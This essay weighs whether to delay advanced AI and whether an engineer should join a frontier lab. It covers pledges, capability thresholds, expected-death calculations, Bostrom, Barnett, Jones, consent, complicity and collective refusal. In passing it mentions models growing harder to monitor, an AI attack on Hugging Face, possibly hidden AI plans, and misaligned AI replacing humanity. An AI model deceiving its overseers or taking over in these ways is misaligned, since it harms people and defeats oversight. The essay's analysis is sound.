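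A company can also promise to slow down only if everyone else does. That removes the risk of falling behind, but one unwilling rival releases everyone from the promise. techtrenches.dev made this criticism of a pledge Anthropic offered in June. OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for international oversight that month, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*. Anthropic's November delay goes further than its June pledge because it doesn't depend on rivals, but the company alone decides when it has done enough to restart.

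Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve that model's successors, and this rule has a similar weakness. It exempts alignment, security and safety work, but much of that work also improves capability, so the company has to decide which projects the rule covers. Embedded evaluators could check those decisions if they were able to see the projects and publish their findings.

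### The Altman–Brockman proposal

On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed standards for every frontier company. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They want limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

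They present shared standards as a solution to the race problem, because a careful company would no longer be at a disadvantage. OpenAI made its September decision without knowing whether other companies followed comparable rules. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. *Governance of superintelligence*, an earlier OpenAI statement by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, had a different emphasis. It warned that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and might require something like global surveillance.

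The thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word in a text. Lower scores are better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a common measure and published OpenAI's results, even though they help competitors judge the company's position. On his logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

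An agreement might, for example, bar developers from training a model that scores below 0.70 until they can reliably monitor one that scores 0.76. Altman and Brockman want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitoring, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. But they don't say where that threshold should be.

Step-by-step reasoning can also make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous model. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies too, and OpenAI's figures come from its own private code. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal leaves open who would verify compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

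These omissions matter because, in the race model, developers that learn how close their rivals are may cut back on safety to keep up. Publishing capability scores without an enforceable limit gives them that information. The same scores could help enforce a limit if inspectors can confirm them and violations have consequences. Publishing them is therefore a useful first step only if the rest of the agreement follows.

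Amodei proposes that the state enforce the limits. Public agencies or licensed outside testers would test models and could block their training or release. A company could not opt out, as it can from a voluntary agreement, and a careful company would not have to trust its competitors to comply. American law would still not bind Chinese developers, so the United States would need a lead over them, export controls or an agreement with China to keep them from taking advantage of the slower pace.

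## What delay costs the people alive today

A slower pace has a downside even if no rival takes advantage of it. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from disease and old age. If very capable AI would have saved them, people who delay it by a year out of caution let tens of millions die.

The break-even rule left these people out, and that matters a great deal to someone who cares mainly about people who already exist.

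### The case for hurrying

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery. The operation might kill the patient at once. Without it, the patient's risk of dying on any given day is small, but the patient probably has only months to live. A successful operation would give the patient many more years in better health, so a sensible patient may accept a large risk of dying in surgery.

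Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, supports speeding AI up, mainly because he expects it to bring faster medical progress and greater wealth to billions of living people (Barnett 2026, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*). He also points out that nearly every story in which AI kills everyone assumes an extraordinarily capable AI. In a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, AI quickly develops molecular machines at least as sophisticated as living cells. Barnett replies that technology this powerful could just as easily cure ageing.

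He is right that the danger and the benefit both depend on AI being very capable. But the benefit also depends on the AI doing what people want, so anyone weighing the two has to multiply the benefit by the chance that AI goes well.

A commenter suggested speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down large language models, to get the cures without the danger. Barnett doubts this would work. More medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners depended on other industries, including large plants for liquefying helium. He expects general-purpose AI agents to help build such industries, and thinks these agents are dangerous precisely because they are useful.

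His example also suggests that cures would arrive slowly even after very capable AI does. Delay would still do nearly as much harm, because if every cure comes ten years after the AI, delaying the AI by a year delays every cure by a year.

### When a year's delay saves more lives than it costs

The world has about 8.2 billion people, so 62 million deaths a year is about 0.76 per cent of the population. Let d be this share and R be the risk of catastrophe if AI arrives on time. Assume for now that a catastrophe kills everyone and that a good outcome ends nearly all deaths.

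If AI arrives on time, the expected share of today's people who survive is 1 − R. If it arrives a year later, a share d has already died, but the others face a risk of only R − k. The expected share of survivors is then (1 − d) × (1 − R + k). This is larger than 1 − R when, to a close approximation,

k > d × (1 − R).

The factor 1 − R is there because deaths during the wait count against delay only if AI would have gone well. If AI would have killed everyone, those people would have died anyway.

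At a risk of 52 per cent, the threshold is 0.76 × 0.48, or about 0.36 of a percentage point a year. If a year's delay lowers the risk by 2 percentage points (k = 2), it prevents about 164 million expected deaths from catastrophe and adds about 30 million from other causes.

The engineer can do the same calculation for her 21-minute speedup. About 2,500 people die in 21 minutes, and since AI has a 48 per cent chance of going well, her speedup saves about 1,200 of them in expectation. It also adds 0.00008 percentage points to the risk, which is about 6,600 expected deaths. If k were 0.2 instead of 2, the added risk would cause only about 660 expected deaths, and her capability work would save more people than it killed.

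In the original break-even rule, R cancelled out, so only k mattered. Here the level of risk matters too, because people lose less by waiting for AI when it is more likely to kill them. The table uses the earlier weights on alignment being easy, solvable or impossible.

| Easy / solvable / impossible | Risk | Value of an extra year (k) | Threshold | Effect of a year's delay on people alive now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
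| 90 / 10 / 0 | 7% | 0.67 points | 0.70 points | About 3 million fewer survive |
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 52% | 2 points | 0.36 points | About 130 million more survive |
| 10 / 30 / 60 | 82% | 2 points | 0.14 points | About 150 million more survive |
| 0 / 10 / 90 | 97% | 0.67 points | 0.02 points | About 50 million more survive |

The optimist in the first row and the pessimist in the last agree that an extra year of delay lowers the risk by two-thirds of a point. If both care only about people alive now, the optimist should narrowly oppose the delay and the pessimist should support it.

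The threshold also depends on how many deaths good AI would prevent and how many people a catastrophe would kill. If good AI prevented only half of all deaths, the threshold at 52 per cent would halve to 0.18. Bostrom notes that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. If a catastrophe killed half of humanity and the survivors lost nothing, the threshold would double to about 0.73.

Barnett's judgements fit this rule. He would accept a year's delay that lowered the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, but not a decade's delay that lowered it by 1 point. He says the decade's delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths, though at today's death rate it would be about 620 million. His case for acceleration therefore depends on k being small. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would barely reduce the risk.

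Barnett argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them. A commenter replied that people find it harder to adapt when a technology changes very fast, so learning from use seems to favour gradual progress. People also can't learn from an accident that kills everyone. Barnett added in January 2026 that current models behaved ethically in the vast majority of conversations, and that he saw no evidence that this was deceptive. The attack on Hugging Face six months later showed that good behaviour in ordinary conversations may not carry over to other situations, though it did not reveal a long-hidden plan.

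### Counting years of life, illness and poverty

Counting years of life instead of lives tends to make delay look better unless AI ends ageing. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while a catastrophe would also kill the young. But if AI ends ageing, an 85-year-old who dies just before it arrives loses as many years as a child would.

Delay also gives everyone another year of ordinary life before the gamble. On the other hand, if AI would have cured illness and ended poverty, people spend that year worse off than they could have been. Suppose a person who reaches a good outcome has Y years left, each worth q times as much as a year now, and that waiting uses up one of them. Launching on time is then worth (1 − R) × q × Y. Waiting a year is worth

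1 + (1 − d) × (1 − R + k) × q × (Y − 1).

Setting the two equal gives the break-even value of k, which the table shows for a risk of 52 per cent. In the second row, AI ends ageing, so waiting doesn't use up any of the later years.

| What counts | Break-even k |
|---|---|
| Lives only | 0.36 points |
| Years of life, if AI ends ageing and people live 1,400 more years | 0.29 points |
| Years of life, if people live 60 more years no better than today's | Below zero |
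| The same, if each year is three times as good | 0.62 points |
| The same, if each year is ten times as good | 1.02 points |

In the third row, delay is worthwhile even if it does nothing to reduce the risk, because a modest gain in lifespan does not justify a 52 per cent chance of death. Illness and poverty make delay less worthwhile. Someone who thinks present life is very bad compared with what AI could offer should accept delay only if each year of it reduces the risk by about 1 point. The illustrative k of 2 still exceeds that.

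### Bostrom's calculation of the best date

Bostrom's paper works out when a person who cares only about existing people should want superintelligence to arrive, and leaves future generations for later work. He assumes people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He also assumes that with it, everyone would have the same chance of dying each year as a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

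He first compares launching immediately with never launching. Launching gives more expected years of life if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life afterwards were also twice as good.

The 97 per cent figure means only that a terrible gamble could be better than never building superintelligence. Someone who can wait for better odds should usually refuse the gamble.

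Bostrom then lets people choose the date. He assumes that safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. If the initial risk is p₀, r is the rate at which it falls, m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ is the rate after a successful one, the best time to wait is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

When the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. Some of his results are below.

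| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety improves very quickly, people don't need to wait long, and when it improves very slowly, they usually gain too little by waiting. If a risk of 52 per cent falls by 2 points in the first year, a relative rate of just under 4 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about eight years.

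His model overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that everyone, whatever their age, has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 years left but is about three times the actual death rate. At a risk of 52 per cent, the model puts the break-even k at about 1.1 points, compared with 0.29 at the actual death rate. The difference shrinks over several decades, because most people alive now will be old or dead by then.

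Bostrom also calculates how people's preferences change the best time to launch. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years before preferences are included. It rises to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before. If life after launch is also twice as good, the best wait drops to 6.7 years. If people are also moderately averse to risk, it is 8.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 21 per cent.

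### When he favours a short delay

Later in the paper, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent and before they deploy it fully. They can then test the system itself and use it to help with the research. In one example, such a system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, then 25 per cent for the following year, and more slowly after that.

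In this example the best pause is about nine months if the initial risk is 20 per cent, 16 months if it is 50 per cent, and just over two years if it is 80 per cent. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is that someone who puts the initial risk at 50 per cent and could also shorten the first five years should skip them and then pause for the same 16 months.

This is the best argument in the paper for the engineer to take a capability job, but it works only if the developers actually pause. After skipping the first five years, they would face a 50 per cent risk, which the 16-month pause would cut to about 26 per cent. If competition forced them to deploy at once, the risk would stay at 50 per cent. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to take precautions, but he notes that any current lead is only a few months. He also says that his analysis does not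 by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could do harm, such as turning into a permanent ban.

Better medicine could make a longer wait attractive. If the death rate fell to the level expected after superintelligence before launch, the best pause in the example with a 50 per cent risk would lengthen from 16 months to more than six years. Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is, but he thinks it more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away.

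People's interests also conflict. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one. Bostrom concludes that a society that gives priority to its worst-off members should launch sooner. He rejects the objection that people over 70 have already had a full life and that the young have more to lose, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, which found that more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

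### Whether wealth is worth the risk

Governments often justify fast AI development by the economic growth it could bring. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones examines how much danger people should accept for that growth. He imagines AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction for each year of use. Both numbers are illustrative.

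People gain from another year of AI as long as the extra consumption is worth more to them than the added chance of death. Because the growth rate is 10 times the risk, they should stop when a year of life becomes worth 10 years of consumption. For an American today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly 6 years of consumption. That ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

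How soon the ratio reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. One common assumption is logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The ratio then reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and people have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value somewhat faster, so that no amount of consumption can raise wellbeing above a fixed ceiling, people stop using the AI after four and a half years. By then they are 57 per cent richer and have run a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they shouldn't use the AI at all under either assumption.

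In a second version of the model, with a one-off risk of extinction, Jones also lets AI lengthen life. Under the steeper assumption, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent for 10 per cent growth, and only 7.1 per cent for infinite consumption. If AI brings 10 per cent growth and also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29 per cent. Supporters of acceleration therefore have a much stronger case when they argue from medicine than from growth. Even so, 29 per cent is well below the risk the engineer expects.

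Jones mentions two ways his model understates how cautious people would be. It leaves out the option of waiting for the risk to fall. It also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, while many people think it is worse.

### Future generations

Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, would accept delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. Ord estimates that a year's progress is worth only as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in humanity's chance of survival. On that estimate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.0001 percentage points, about 1/3,600 of the 0.36 points needed when only present lives count.

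Bostrom's earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* is a main source of this view. In Barnett's summary of it, faster technology might save billions of lives, but extinction would prevent more than 10²³ future lives. Even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would then outweigh any benefit of speed to people alive today.

The two views lead to the same advice when k is 2, and to different advice only when k is between 0.0001 and 0.36 points. For example, if k were 0.2, a year's delay would cause about 13 million more deaths among people alive today than it prevented, and a longtermist would still favor the delay.

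Barnett rejects the longtermist comparison for two reasons. The first is that it assumes a catastrophe leaves nothing of value behind. That would be true of a huge asteroid, but AI that destroyed humanity would probably build its own civilisation. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for 8 billion people, but a utilitarian, who wants the most wellbeing no matter who has it, need not think the future had lost its value. Some reply that machines would not be conscious, but Barnett sees no good reason to assume that only biological minds can matter.

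His argument depends on more than the possibility that AI minds matter. For the longtermist threshold to rise from 0.0001 to 0.36, the expected value of a future run by such AI would have to be at least 99.97 per cent of the value of humanity's future. It would be strange to trust an AI that had just killed everyone as much as humanity, although someone who has no idea which future would be better might treat the two as equal. One commenter also suspected that such an AI would turn resources into wellbeing much less well than people would.

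Barnett's second reason is uncertainty. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, so he thinks nobody can credibly claim to know the effects of delaying AI over billions of years. Supporters of delay would have to show that it permanently improves the future rather than merely postponing a world run by AI. He would therefore rely on predictable effects, which are mostly near-term.

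This is a good reason to distrust detailed predictions, but extinction is easier to predict than most things because it lasts. A commenter imagined going back 5 million years and guessing what the arrival of humans would mean for chimpanzees. The commenter could not have predicted many details, but might have guessed that humans would dominate and chimpanzees would decline. Uncertainty also has to be extreme to change the answer. If a lower risk of catastrophe had only a 1 per cent chance of making a lasting difference, the longtermist threshold would rise a hundredfold, to 0.01 of a point. Barnett can still refuse to let small chances of enormous value decide the matter, as many people would.

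Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble even for humanity as a whole, and that developers who care mainly about themselves would accept more. Spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce the risk, since a developer waiting for better odds might launch once the techniques improved them.

### Consent

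A heart patient decides whether to have an operation, but with AI a few companies would be making that kind of decision for everyone, including people who feel perfectly well. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom does not discuss consent in his paper. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks it reasonable to ask for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population first.

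Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's calculations reflect what people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Many also care about future generations, whom Bostrom leaves out. Häggström considers it paternalistic to tell people that they are confused about their own interests, especially when the AI might kill everyone.

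Supporters of acceleration can answer that nobody asked the dying if they would wait. Barnett adds that holding back a whole society usually takes coercion, and he would start from a presumption of liberty. But a person's freedom to take risks doesn't normally include risking other people's lives. The objection that the dying never agreed to wait is harder to dismiss. A vote would not fully settle it, because the median age of the world's population is a little over 30, and most voters could wait longer than the old and the ill.

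### Killing and failing to save

The break-even rule counts all deaths equally, but many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. A developer would be killing people if its AI destroyed humanity, but failing to save people from disease if it waited. If each death caused by AI counts as much as ten deaths that faster progress would have prevented, the threshold at a 52 per cent risk falls from 0.36 to about 0.04 of a point.

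The usual reply is that a government that forbids AI development does more than fail to help, because it stops people who are trying to help. That is a fair objection to a ban on something safe. But a harbour master may stop a lifeboat from leaving if it is likely to ram other ships, and 52 per cent is a high chance.

The reply is even weaker against the engineer, because turning down the job stops nobody from looking for a cure, and she can look for one herself. The distinction between killing and failing to save would decide her case only if k were between about 0.04 and 0.36. Above that range, her capability work causes more deaths among people alive today than it prevents, even if every death counts the same.

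## Whether taking part can be wrong even if it does good

So far the engineer has judged the job by its effects. Many people think she could correctly calculate that taking the job lowers the risk and still be wrong to take it. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and the strain on the family is harming his small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue without George, and that the next candidate would pursue it with more zeal.

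A utilitarian would tell George to accept, since his family gains and the weapons research slows down. Williams thought this was the wrong answer. He objected to negative responsibility, the view that George is responsible for whatever he knowingly fails to prevent. On that view, what George must do with his own life depends on another man's enthusiasm for weapons. Williams thought it absurd to ask someone to drop a commitment he has built his life around because other people's plans mean that dropping it would do more good, and he called this an attack on the person's integrity. He didn't rest his case on how miserable George would be, because a utilitarian who believes that accepting is best has to treat George's bad feelings about it as irrational.

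Williams thought integrity could be outweighed. In his second case, Jim comes across soldiers in South America who are about to shoot twenty captives. If Jim shoots one, they will free the other nineteen. Williams supposed that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but he denied that this was obvious. He gave no rule for deciding cases that fall between George's and Jim's.

### From the weapons laboratory to the frontier company

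A small change puts the engineer in George's position. Her work would bring AI forward by about 105 minutes if nobody else would do it. If the company would otherwise hire someone who gets 20 per cent more done, her taking the job delays AI by 21 minutes and lowers the risk by 0.00008 of a percentage point, but only because she is less useful to her employer than the other candidate.

Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", describes a practical problem with this kind of plan. He imagines a scientist who joins a weapons laboratory to work as slowly as he can without being dismissed. Constantly deceiving people at work may make him deceitful in the rest of his life, and if he campaigns against such weapons he will look like a hypocrite. An engineer who deliberately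 works slowly at a frontier company has the same problems, and her colleagues would have less reason to listen when she warns them about safety. A careful utilitarian can count these harms, since they are also effects of taking part.

George's laboratory also differs from AI companies in its aim. It exists to develop weapons, while they are trying to build something that many people worried about AI would welcome if it were safe. Carlsmith thinks humanity will eventually need advanced AI, or something equally capable, to come close to its full potential. An engineer who objects to the speed and the danger can act on that objection by doing safety research inside a company, but George is offered no comparable job. Williams's argument therefore applies best to an engineer who takes a job advancing AI capabilities only because someone keener would otherwise have it. Even she is less certain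 of the alternative than George, who knows exactly who will take the job if he refuses.

### Contributions too small to notice

Glover warns that big problems distort judgement by making small effects seem negligible. Saving one person matters just as much when millions of others are still in danger. Her speedup of 21 minutes is tiny compared with the four years that remain, but on the illustrative figures it causes about 5,400 more expected deaths among people alive now than it prevents.

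He separates two ways in which a small act can seem not to matter. An election has a sharp boundary, so a vote changes the result only if it tips the balance. The other kind of case has no such boundary, as when someone leaves a heater on during a power shortage. This might lengthen the blackout by a hundredth of a second for everyone, which nobody notices, but the more people do it, the longer the blackout lasts.

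Glover thinks it is a mistake to count the heater's harm as zero. He describes a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. Each plate held a hundred beans, so the villagers go hungry again, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any villager. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, as much as when he stole a whole lunch.

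The engineer's work has both kinds of effect. Testers and legislators lose a little time, as the villagers lose beans. But whether alignment research finishes before very capable AI arrives is more like an election. Her 21 minutes change that result only if researchers would have finished within exactly those minutes. With a 30 per cent chance that alignment is solvable, and an even spread of 0 to 15 years for the work it needs, the probability is

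0.30 × 0.00004 ÷ 15 = 0.0000008,

or 1 in 1.25 million. This is the same 0.00008 of a percentage point as before. She will almost certainly make no difference, and there is a tiny chance that she makes all the difference.

Kagan (2011) discusses cases where an act has bad results if enough people do it, although no single act seems to matter. He argues that someone who doesn't know whether her act will make a difference should count the chance that it will. If she knows that it won't, he accepts that the consequences give her no reason to refrain. An engineer might know that her work in a particular week won't make a difference, for example if a training run can't start until a shipment of chips arrives, but she can't know this about her whole career.

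The most famous version of the problem comes from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, and the New Statesman has retold it. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of all thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, and by the end every victim is in agony. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) connects the puzzle with the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which may have slightly harmed many people without their noticing. In the engineer's case, each person's chance of dying rises by less than one in a million. If 10,000 engineers each do this, simply adding these increases gives 0.8 of a percentage point.

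Parfit at first argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Four years later, in a draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew the claim that people sometimes need to appeal to these joint effects. The change matters to the engineer only if her own effect is zero. If she speeds AI up by even a few minutes, the break-even rule already counts that against her. But if an equally good outsider would otherwise start on the same day, her refusal achieves nothing. Taking the job could still be wrong on Parfit's earlier view, but on his later view it would have to be wrong for some other reason.

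### Complicity

Many people would say that taking part can be wrong even if it does good, because it can make someone complicit, which means knowingly contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. A getaway driver is complicit in a robbery even if the gang had a second driver waiting. Katz, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, argues that a shopper can contribute causally to a seller's wrongdoing without making any difference to it. Katz leaves open whether such a small contribution should trouble the shopper.

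The engineer first has to say what the company is doing wrong. One answer, from Carlsmith, is that a private company should never have the power to put everyone alive in such danger. If that is what's wrong, frontier companies are doing it now, whether or not a catastrophe follows. Her company could still be doing wrong even if, as she might reply, it lowers the total risk, just as a surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient even if the operation makes the patient safer.

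How complicit someone is depends partly on what they intend. A driver who wants a robbery to succeed is more complicit than one who discovers halfway what the passengers are doing and keeps going out of fear. An engineer who wants her company to reach superintelligence first shares its aim, while a safety researcher who would be glad to see the project stopped does not. The researcher still knows that her work helps the company, so her good intentions reduce her complicity without removing it. Those intentions also have to be real. Carlsmith's example of a bad excuse is that others will build the technology anyway "and I want to be part of the action".

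The importance of her role also matters. Someone who designs the largest training runs is more deeply involved than a cook in the staff canteen, even if the company could easily replace either of them. A well-known safety researcher may add little to capability but a good deal to public trust in the company. Carlsmith worried that joining Anthropic would suggest more approval than he felt, and he wrote his post partly to make clear how far his approval went.

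George's poverty gives him an excuse that an engineer with several good offers lacks. After accepting a job, people can still turn down a project, object to a release or resign, if they can afford to. Carlsmith intends to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. An engineer who takes on a mortgage that only a frontier company's salary can cover gives up much of that freedom.

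Complicity is a reason against taking part, but other reasons can outweigh it. An aid agency that pays a militia to let food through helps the militia, but may still be right to pay. For a safety researcher, complicity mainly means that she should expect to do more good before she accepts a job. For a capability engineer whose job already fails the break-even rule, it is a further reason against doing the job.

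### The person and the institution

Carlsmith thinks a company's net harm isn't enough to make it wrong for an individual to work there. In a footnote, he accepts that the good the individual does isn't enough to make the job permissible either, because the work might still break a moral rule that doesn't depend on consequences.

The engineer might also go wrong by considering only what her own choice causes. Under some decision theories, people should take account of others who reason as they do. If she thinks very much like a hundred other candidates, her decision is evidence of what they will decide, even though she never speaks to them. Under another approach, she should follow the policy she would have chosen for everyone in such positions before she knew which position would be hers. Either approach could count against taking a job that looks harmless when she considers only her own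 choice.

Carlsmith has what he calls a reasonably strong intuition that some people he knows, including Hubinger and Ethan Perez at Anthropic, are right to do safety work where they are. He relies on this intuition instead of working through the arguments above. If it is reliable, the simple argument that nobody should work at a company because it is harmful must be incomplete.

This is a fair reply to a universal ban, because a single permissible case is enough to refute it. It doesn't justify much else. He is judging people he knows, in a kind of job he was about to take, and an intuition about safety researchers is weak evidence about capability engineers. The reader who wanted him to lobby for a treaty also objected that he had ignored the option of working against the harmful institution. That objection is stronger as a point about ethics than as career advice, because someone who believes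 a company is wronging everyone alive needs a good reason to help it when she could be helping to restrain it.

### If every worried engineer refused

The thought "someone will replace me" is partly true because other people think it too. Suppose half the candidates next in line for the engineer's job share her fears. If each takes the job because the next one would, they are one another's replacements. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls this reasoning dangerous decision theory, because the small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher followed it.

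Suppose 1,000 worried engineers, a tenth of the field, together refuse to take part. If λ is 0.5 and four years remain, the result depends on how many of them the companies can replace.

| Replacement | Fall in the field's effort | Delay | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2% | 15 days | 0.08 points |
| 0.5 | 5% | 38 days | 0.21 points |
| 0 | 10% | 79 days | 0.43 points |

The first row is the total delay if 1,000 engineers refuse separately, at 21 minutes each. The other rows are more realistic, because a smaller share of engineers is replaced when many refuse at once. Refusing together can therefore achieve several times as much per person, though it only delays AI.

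A mass refusal could also backfire, because frontier companies would lose the staff most likely to object to a dangerous release. The companies might face one decision that could lower the risk by half a percentage point. In that case, if replacement is 0.5, the refusal does more harm than good if those 1,000 people could have raised the chance of the right choice by more than about 42 percentage points. A tenth of the field might manage that by threatening to resign, but they can only make that threat while they work at the companies.

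None of this shows that one engineer should refuse alone. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, doubts that it helps to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. A full description of her act includes the fact that someone else will take the job if she refuses. If we imagine everyone doing what that full description says, we usually reach the same answer as when we consider her act alone. If she leaves out what others will do, her choice may lead to a worse result, as when a country disarms because every country ought to and is then destroyed.

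Carlsmith makes a similar point about companies. Under some decision theories, Anthropic might have reason to stop racing because it wants all racers to stop. He replies that some developers say they will keep racing whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's choice isn't correlated with theirs. By the same reasoning, the engineer can count at most the people who think as she does. Together they might cause 38 days of delay, but not a halt.

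Fanciullo, in *The Psychological Basis of Collective Action*, suggests that groups can escape the problem by ensuring that each person's act would make a difference. Engineers could attempt this with a conditional pledge to refuse frontier capability jobs once 1,000 of them have signed. No one would give up a salary without helping to cause a delay, and the thousandth signature would trigger the whole delay.

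Engineers who refuse can also influence others. Glover calls it a spiral when the number of people doing something leads more people to do it. If every two public refusals lead to one more on average, a single refusal makes two in total, counting the first (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). Coxon was trying to start something like this when he urged colleagues to consider resigning. Glover cautions that it is hard to predict where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow.

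Scientists have tried collective refusal before. In 1995, on the fiftieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, the physicist Hans Bethe, a leader of the wartime bomb project, called on scientists to stop work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Bomb parents wonder what they did wrong* thought no scientist of his stature had called for such a boycott before. The reviewer added that the boycott would have ended a large American weapons programme if scientists had joined it, though Bethe himself seemed to support parts of that programme. His appeal had no list of names or starting date, so each scientist had little reason to expect others to join.

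If a boycott did begin, an engineer who took a job that someone else had refused would cancel part of that person's sacrifice. Lyons compares people who leave a joint effort to others with someone who stops helping to push a car uphill. Glover agrees that this is unfair in the case of the car, because the others have to push harder, but not in the case of voting, because one person's abstention doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a course summary of Glover's essay, replies that someone who cares about fairness may object even when nobody bears an extra burden. The engineer would be acting unfairly on either view.

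### When one optimist can act for everyone

Suppose ten research groups independently discover a cheaper way to train models. Publishing it would raise the risk of catastrophe, but each group has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging this and concluding that publication would help. If any group can publish alone, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

If publication needed the agreement of at least six groups, the chance of a harmful method being published would be about 1 in 6,800, and a beneficial method would still be approved more than 99 per cent of the time. When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everybody, and that person has often made a mistake. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

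Members of real groups share evidence and commercial pressures, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten always judged alike, the chance of publication would be 10 per cent with or without a vote. The curse matters most to a founder or a researcher with an unpublished method, because either can release something that everyone else was holding back. It matters much less to the engineer, whose company will otherwise hire someone else for the job.

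Conjecture gives this problem as one reason to hold arguments for advancing capability to a higher standard than usual. It compares such arguments with arguments for theft, which people accept only when the need is very clear, and writes that "the case should be overwhelming". Its other reason is that people can gain money and prestige by finding reasons to build more capable AI, so convincing arguments for it will appear whether or not they are right.

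The commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind disagreed about the incentives. In his experience, alignment researchers felt social pressure to work on safety and were uncomfortable with speeding AI up. Conjecture answered that alignment researchers live among people who build AI, and that many work for the companies building it. The commenter also wanted Conjecture to argue for its conclusion directly instead of asserting a burden of proof.

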